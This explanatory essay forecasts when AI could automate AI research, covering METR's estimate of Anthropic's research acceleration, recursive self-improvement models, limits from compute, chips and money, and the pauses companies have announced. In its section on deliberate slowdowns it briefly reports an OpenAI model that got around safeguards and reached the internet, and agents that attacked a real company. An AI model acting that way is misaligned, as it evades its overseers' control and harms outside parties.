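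METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It examined algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. But it said it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it got more information. The finding also concerns whether capabilities can keep improving, which they could do without the pace increasing further. METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration, but it had not measured a second doubling.

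### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the argument for the 80% figure and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed material. It admitted that the public now had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

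Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled a company's pace would be valuable to any competitor. Still, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to make fast progress. It also decided what METR could see and what everyone else could read. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

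The size of the acceleration mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year. It planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor all AI development inside the company by the time it reached that point. In its August risk report, Anthropic said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The company's statement was strictly correct, but the uncertainty in such an estimate is far larger than the 0.03 gap. Cotra, who had read her METR colleagues' report, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

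McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Rodriguez reports that the company has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The claim is therefore partly a forecast, and companies have legal reasons to disclose risks early in such filings. Even so, it is a change from April, when Anthropic was well short of a doubling by its own account. Anthropic did not say in the filing how it would respond, only that it was evaluating the implications.

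## Turning faster research into a date

If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, a forecaster could halve the time left in an older forecast, provided the new pace holds. The pace may keep rising, because faster progress soon gives the company better AI for research, or it may fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Which effect is stronger will influence when AI can do all of a company's research, and will influence what happens afterwards even more.

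### When progress speeds up by itself

Better AI does more research, which produces more efficient algorithms, and these produce better AI from the same amount of compute. This feedback loop slows as ideas get harder to find, and it is also limited by the compute researchers need for experiments to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with final training runs using the rest.

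The paper, whose lead author works at METR, gives a condition for the loop to overcome both obstacles. Suppose that staff and compute stay fixed while algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let *E* be the percentage by which the absolute gain in efficiency per month then rises. If *E* is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Above 1, the growth rate itself rises, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, progress gradually fades. If *E* stays constant, it follows that:

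next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1 − *E*)

| *E* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | 20 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | Just under 6 years |

A loop only slightly above the threshold therefore speeds up gradually at first. In theory, the last row reaches infinite efficiency in less than eight years, but only because the later doublings take days and then seconds. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite unless the time each pass through the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. A company has to spend time training a model before it can use it for research. If no doubling could take less than three months, growth in the last row would accelerate for ten doublings and then continue at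 one doubling every three months. That is still a 16-fold improvement every year, so Ord's argument is much stronger against infinite growth than against very fast growth.

### How strong the loop was in September

Nobody can observe *E* directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rearranged their condition into three factors that are easier to estimate. Progress speeds up by itself if:

return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

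The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI labour. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes the return 1. On that assumption, companies would have had to triple their research effort every year just to keep their algorithms improving at a steady rate.

The last factor, about 6.5, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one. Tripling efficiency raises the logarithm by 1.1, which adds about seven points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of their own uplift, the authors estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

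A year of better algorithms adds seven points. To repeat that progress with no new staff or chips, they would have to triple the amount of research. Each point increases research by 9%, so together they don't quite double it. The product of the three factors is about 0.6, so the authors concluded that the loop was not strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They also thought it was getting stronger, and didn't rule out that it would reach the threshold soon.

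This conclusion depends on rough inputs. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, each ECI point would have to add about 23%. But if algorithms are improving tenfold a year, as one estimate listed in the paper suggests, the requirement falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

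A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency seems too high, though. It would add 15 points a year to the index, and the usual four- to fivefold growth in training compute would add about ten more, for a total of about 25. Epoch measured about 14. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the total would be about 17, which is much closer.

The condition also changes once AI does all the research. More efficient algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and human work no longer limits the feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this case and finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which favours acceleration. But it measures effort by the number of human researchers. If growing compute for experiments also contributed to their discoveries, effort grew faster than the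 number of researchers, and the return to research is lower than this measure suggests.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates the loop from the present until superintelligence, using effective compute to represent capability. At each level of capability, the model combines the work of programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. Coding labour, research taste and compute for experiments then determine how quickly algorithms improve. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise capability to the next level.

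In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. In the second, it takes over choosing experiments until it no longer needs human researchers and qualifies as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). After that, the pace depends on whether AI improves its own research ability faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's December settings, better research taste alone was enough to make progress keep accelerating in 38% of simulations.

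Some inputs come from measurements, such as the growth of compute and of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters have to judge the rest, including the capability an AC requires, how quickly taste improves as models get better, and how much more a researcher with outstanding taste achieves than a typical one. In August, Lifland put the last ratio at 4 and Brendan Halstead put it at 4.35. They disagreed more about how quickly taste improves, which Lifland set at 2.3 in the model's units, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3.

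Lifland and Halstead relied partly on a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. According to the AI Futures Project, the test's preliminary results show Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks whose answers can be verified. Such a test leaves out much of what makes taste valuable.

### Uplift and revenue as anchors

Until August 2026, the model used METR's time horizons to determine the capability an AC requires. People dispute which horizon an AC requires and how horizons will grow, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

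For uplift, they subtracted 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all, and assumed that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. In the simple version:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so on these estimates the AC arrives in May 2028.

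The doubling time is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's calculation. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose in seven months from a median of 1.25 among heavy users of Claude Code to an average of 4 for Mythos Preview. Taken literally, these figures mean that the uplift in excess of 1 doubled every two months. This was lengthened to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth had been slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the AC would arrive in November 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.2 and his other figures were unchanged, it would arrive in May 2029.

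The revenue method assumes that a company's sales rise exponentially with the capability of its models. So far, revenue at the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The authors guess how much a company would be earning when it reaches an AC, then calculate how many more points that would take. If they guessed ten times its present revenue, for example, the company would need another 15 points, or about a year of progress at the August 2026 rate.

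Accountants can measure revenue, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for its customers, and nobody knows what a company with an AC would earn. The forecast assumed that growth would slow to a median of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

All three methods gave similar dates for an AC, which impressed Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters before calculating the results. The agreement should impress others less, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters. The model still left out something important, as METR's report on Anthropic soon showed.

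### The update of 10 November 2026

METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. METR's index estimate of 1.9 gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up at least this large by November at less than 4%.

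They stressed that this is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. One reason is that part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which were growing anyway. In Cunningham's figures, algorithms contribute seven points a year and training compute ten. Raising the total 1.7-fold without faster growth in compute would take an extra 12 points, all from algorithms, which would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before.

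The team then estimated the date of a SAR in six ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Staff's estimates of how much more they get done with AI | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Shares of work at each level of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Late 2027 |
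| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A loop in which better software alone sustains the acceleration | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods allow for no further acceleration. The estimate based on research taste is July or September, depending on whether the parameters are fixed or treated as uncertain. In either case, the recent pace only has to continue for about another year. Since Anthropic is still adding staff and compute, a loop below the threshold would not rule out a SAR in 2027.

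That method works only if taste keeps improving as quickly as scores on well-specified tests. METR's own results ten days later suggest it may not, since models designed no useful tests of AI. Extrapolating automation levels has a similar problem. A SAR needs something close to the index's highest level, and AI had not reached that level in any area, so there is no trend to extend.

The date from the uplift-per-ECI-point method depends on when AI began to help. If the staff's reports are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, its effect has grown more abruptly, and the date becomes July. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a SAR before then, but only if software improvements can sustain an acceleration without more hardware. Cunningham's paper and Forethought's analysis leave that uncertain.

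For the last method, the team ran the AI Futures Model with its existing parameter ranges and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In the median simulation kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which helps explain the early date. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Most of the simulations it had first kept had a smaller speed-up in May, followed by a more sudden rise.

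Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. A very surprising measurement can be a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. As an invented example, suppose that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance beforehand, and that METR would report one with a probability of 60% if it were real and 10% if the true speed-up were much smaller. The report then raises the chance from 4% to only 20%, because correct reports (0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024) are a fifth of the total once false alarms (0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096) are included. If the probability of a false alarm were 2% instead of 10%, the report would raise the chance to 56%.

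There was also good reason to doubt the model. In December 2025, the project had moved its dates for full coding automation three to five years later than in *AI 2027*, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's finding, if correct, directly contradicts that change. The team looked for the parameter or assumption responsible, but described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Until someone finds the fault, it is hard to know how much to trust the simulations that happened to match.

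Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several use the pace of progress at Anthropic, and the others rely on the company's staff surveys or its ratings of its own automation. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or its models do better on tests than in research, several dates would be too early for the same reason. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular curve, but not that Anthropic's figures are representative or correctly interpreted.

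The authors' final forecasts were less extreme than the filtered model's. They all expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also acknowledged that staff may overestimate their uplift.

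### Why the acceleration may not sustain itself

METR's doubling does not show that the loop has crossed Cunningham's threshold, because that requires progress to speed up while staff and compute stay fixed, and Anthropic's were growing. *Iron Makes Iron* (Ball, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were sceptical of METR's results because Anthropic's compute spending seemed to be growing even faster than its capabilities. (Ball works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity.) METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, which answers part of the objection, but experiments and research agents also use compute.

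According to Naam's summary, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they did not settle how much came from AI. The two explanations overlap, because a company that finds AI agents useful will buy more compute to run them. They still lead to different forecasts, because if the acceleration needs ever faster growth in spending, it will end when the money runs short.

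A real acceleration can also end early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. If a training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes the first ten times as efficient, the total compute falls from 100% to 55%, and training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the first step needed no compute, training would only be twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the step that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

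They make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop requires only narrow ones, such as optimising algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while AI's skill at most other work improved at its old rate. In that case, a SAR could arrive well before TED-AI, and the 35–65% forecast would be too high even if the team were right about 2027.

METR has tested how much agents can contribute to AI research on their own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment from the first half of 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, and each further 1% took an estimated 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per attempt. The best, Opus 4.8,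 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Apparent gains by two older models were noise.

At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have achieved about 4% with the same money. METR considered this estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain. The two better models are also older than those Anthropic was using in October. The project's maintainer thought most of the AI's ideas were usable but many were not very original. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents could not yet sustain the loop alone than that they gave researchers little help.

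Naam made a similar point with OpenAI's data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and any failure ruined it, the chance of success would be 22%. In real projects, a failed task is less damaging because an agent can often check its work and try again, but a person or program has to notice the mistake first.

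Naam accepted that AI was already making researchers more productive and expected it to improve itself autonomously one day. But he doubted that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, while Cunningham's numbers from the same month imply that it would have to be only about 70% stronger.

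Both predate METR's report. The important question for Cunningham's estimate is whether each extra point on the index now raises research productivity by more than 9%. Lifland and colleagues argue that it must, given how suddenly progress sped up, and the paper had already noted a rise. Naam was not persuaded, and in November he still pointed to slow growth in what agents could reliably do in real research.

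Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the AI Futures update but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He had defended METR's finding, writing as thezvi, so he did not dispute the evidence. He objected that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates produce very different dates, and that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. His caution seems justified while the forecasts rest on a single measured doubling at one company. The same uncertainty also makes it unreasonable to dismiss a SAR in 2027, since the taste extrapolation reaches that year without any further acceleration.

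Better data could narrow the range. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needed more concrete evidence. Cunningham's paper lists what companies could publish, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It also suggests a cheap survey, revealing few secrets, that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little without more compute, adding millions of automated ones may also achieve little.

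## Whether compute, money and policy allow the trend to continue

AI companies have sustained the current rate of progress only by using several times more compute every year, and any forecast that extends a recent trend assumes they can keep increasing compute this quickly. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

### What has driven progress

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* names four drivers of recent progress. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models trained on more text predict it better. The other three are reinforcement learning, letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, and better scaffolds for agents. As an example of longer calculation, OpenAI's model produced over 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach its claimed solution of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. 80,000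 Hours equates that output to more than a thousand years of human thought. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four drivers were still working in October.

More compute and better algorithms underlie these drivers. The first four rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which compares three estimates, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

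| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier models | 5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 to 4 times |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90% interval). Multiplying this by the rate of algorithmic progress gives growth in effective compute of about 15 times a year, or 12 times if both rates are at the low end and 24 times if both are at the high end. A thousandfold increase would then take 2.2 to 2.8 years, so the uncertainty in these rates matters little as long as the growth continues.

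The current growth in training compute is unlikely to last, because it has been twice as fast as growth in the supply of new chips. Companies have made up the difference by training for longer and using a larger share of their chips for training. According to Epoch AI, the length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and companies will reach that limit around 2027. After that, the share of chips used for one run would have to double every year to maintain the current growth. At that rate, a company using a tenth of its chips for its largest run would be using all of them in just over three years.

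Epoch's publications differ on how long the trends will last. *Trends in AI* says they seem set to continue through 2030, but in September 2025 Epoch expected fivefold growth in training compute to last only another year or two. The arithmetic supports the earlier date, unless chip production speeds up.

### Why the next few years may be unusually likely

80,000 Hours argues that if AI can't do much of its own research by about 2028–2032, the yearly chance of reaching that point will fall substantially. Nobody knows how much effective compute the milestone requires. If every tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that reaches it, the chance in a given year depends on how many tenfold increases companies achieve that year, which is currently about 1.2.

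80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and research staff slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years, roughly a third of the present speed. The next table applies this slowdown to a hypothetical milestone with a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030. It compares a chance that falls to 4% a year after 2030 with one that stays at 12%.

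| | 12% every year | 12% until 2030, then 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| Median at the start of 2027 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2035 |
| Median if nothing has happened by the end of 2030 | Mid-2036 | End of 2047 |

If the yearly chance of reaching the milestone is constant, four years without reaching it move the median forecast back by four years, but if the chance is falling, they move it back by more than twelve. Someone who accepts the argument that the chance will fall should therefore become much less confident of an early arrival if AI still needs people to do most of the research by 2030.

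The argument supports the ratio between the two rates, but their level has to come from other evidence, such as what agents can already do. With rates of 3% and 1% instead of 12% and 4%, the milestone would still be three times as likely in a fast year as in a slow one, but its chance of arriving by the end of 2030 would be only 11%. 80,000 Hours very roughly gives a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower route that reaches such AI before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

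The argument also assumes that progress depends on how fast inputs such as compute grow. A company whose compute stopped growing in 2032 would still have far more than in 2027 and could run many more experiments. If breakthroughs arrived in proportion to the number of experiments, the yearly chance of one would not fall. The usual answer is that later ideas are harder to find, so the same number of experiments would produce fewer breakthroughs.

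Assuming a fixed 4% chance each year is too simple. If AI were already doing nearly all of a company's research at the end of 2030, the chance for 2031 would be far higher, however slowly compute was growing.

AI could also keep the yearly chance of reaching the milestone high by improving algorithms itself. If that raised the chance after 2030 from 4% to 8%, the median date after four years without the milestone would be spring 2039 instead of the end of 2047. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, this depends on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. If researchers can demonstrate the most important improvements only with a lot of compute, automated researchers would have to wait for the same chips as everyone else.

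### Money, chips and electricity

80,000 Hours expects a model around 2028 to reach a size that Amodei has projected would cost about $10 billion to train. If the cost then kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run in 2031 would cost about $430 billion. The leading AI companies had combined revenue of around $100 billion a year in autumn 2026. If that continued to triple every year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, enough to pay for such a run. But $10 trillion is nearly a tenth of the world's economic output, and two more triplings would bring revenue close to all of it. A lack of money therefore need not stop the trend before 2030, but spending can't keep growing at the same rate for long afterwards.

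Construction may slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates how long companies wait for compute at each scale of investment. Renting chips takes almost no time and buying them takes about six months. A very large data centre or power plant takes two or three years, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors want to see a return on one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but Epoch moved this to about 2035 after adjusting for longer waits.

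So far, companies have built faster than this suggests. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of construction. Sales of computing power have also grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Even so, more than a year from now, Hyperion would have only about 2.5 times the capacity of the largest data centre known today. That is well short of what fivefold annual growth would require, unless companies train across several sites.

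Chip production is probably the firmest limit. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips, and for years it could make more of them by making fewer chips for phones. AI chips now use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Once they use all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to 80,000 Hours, from 2029 ASML might be able to support only a 20% annual increase in chip production. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold annually, and two years of progress at the current pace would take three to five years. Processors also need memory chips, so a shortage of those would also slow growth.

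High demand could raise the limit on chip production. TSMC has invested $150 billion over the last five years, which is little compared with the trillions AI companies might be earning by 2030. But factories and machines take years to build, so the investment would have to come well before the chips were needed.

Electricity seems easier to obtain, because it is a small part of the cost of running a model and companies could pay two or three times the usual price. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use at least 40%. Companies would still have to get power plants approved and find enough skilled workers to build them.

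Data for pretraining may run short at about the same time. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, has about 240 trillion before filtering out low-quality text. Models can learn from the same text about five times, which makes the archive equivalent to 1,200 trillion tokens, or three times what that run would need. Because the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, this is enough for nine times the compute, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the present rate. Reinforcement learning is a partial substitute, since companies can train new models on older models' correct solutions in fields such as mathematics.

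The cost of running models also matters, because customers and automated researchers compete for the same chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) reported that the price of compute had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. An H100 cost around $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten copies of a model like GPT-5, so each copy cost about 20 cents an hour. Even at several times that price, a copy would be cheap compared with a researcher's salary. Better software and hardware also help. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

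None of these limits seems likely to stop progress in 2027, and METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months. They become much more important around 2029, so forecasters can largely ignore them for 2028 but not for 2032.

### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects a slowdown earlier, because he thinks companies are getting less for their compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift from spending more on pretraining to spending more on running models. Unlike pretraining, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost every time someone uses the model.

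Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand while it was a tiny part of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In February, Ord thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and that companies could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase after that.

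Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a long chain of reasoning and get a single score at the end. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* reports Ord's estimate that this makes reinforcement learning between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining. He also thinks that what a model learns this way transfers less well to other tasks, so benchmarks of programming and mathematics overstate progress elsewhere.

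Part of this has happened. By October, according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning accounted for most training compute, so its compute can no longer grow faster than the total for long. Ord also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, but Epoch's index of test scores has kept rising by 14 points a year. This is only weak evidence against him, because he had warned that companies could keep scores rising by spending more on each answer, and he expected the main effect from 2027.

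A participant in the discussion cited OpenAI's argument that the value of better models also grows exponentially and pays for the extra compute. If an hour of human work has a fixed price, a task that takes twice as long is worth only twice as much, which would not cover a cost that more than doubles. The participant thought this objection too simple, because an agent that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that does half of it and leaves a person to work out the rest. The rapid growth of revenue since February supports OpenAI's argument, at least for now.

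Further pretraining may also improve models more than Ord allowed. 80,000 Hours takes the jump with Claude Mythos as evidence of this, though Todd suspected that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its training compute so quickly. New methods might also replace the old ones, as reasoning models did in 2024. Ord accepts that this could happen but doesn't claim to know whether it will.

Earlier predictions of slower progress are a reason for some caution about this one. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt also saw weaker returns from pretraining, and he expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. They doubled about every four months in the first of those years. But Ord's argument about costs doesn't depend on that forecast, and companies can't cheaply repeat the increases in reinforcement learning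 that made progress so fast in 2025 and 2026.

### Companies that slow down on purpose

Until 2026, forecasters could treat a deliberate slowdown as very unlikely. In August 2026, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* compared the AI industry to a motor race behind a safety car, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks over the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). In September it stopped training and testing most of its capable models after one of them got around safeguards and gained access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

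That month Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreement between companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian governments. He did not ask for a halt. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace development and promised to admit evaluators as well.

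Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House had a plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Vetting might delay products, but it would not by itself stop a company from using a new model for its own research.

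More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend preparing such tools now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for restrictions were growing in Washington by the end of November, when the balance of power there was about to change.

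On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence.

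Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since only the company knew when training was supposed to start and will decide when it is ready. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic's products still came out on schedule.

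Even if Anthropic does everything it has promised, the effect on when transformative AI arrives will be small. Six weeks is about a third of a doubling if each doubling takes four months, and continuing research should recover some of that. If the company finished a frontier model every three months, four 14-day waits would take up 15% of the year. Researchers would use the previous model during those waits, so if each new model made them 10% more productive, they would lose about 1.5% of a year's work.

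Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, which would matter more. If a new model arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would end just as the next model was ready, so AI research would always be one generation behind. A fixed wait has more effect when models arrive faster, so it would slow a runaway feedback loop far more than it would slow today's research.

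Competition makes stricter voluntary limits hard to sustain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped for six months could lose its lead. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

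### What is feasible and what will happen

A forecast of what will happen, rather than what is feasible, has to allow for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown in 2028 and 2029 cut the yearly chance in the earlier example from 12% to 4% in those years, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 would fall from 40% to 29%. If such a slowdown has a 50% chance of happening, the overall chance is about 34%.

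This treats the slowdown as independent of progress, which it probably isn't. Amodei called for one because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because agents had attacked a real company. Faster progress is likely to produce more such warnings, so governments and companies are most likely to intervene if the milestone would otherwise come earliest. If they act in time, allowing for a slowdown should therefore lower the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 or 2028 by a larger proportion than the chance of reaching it in the late 2030s.

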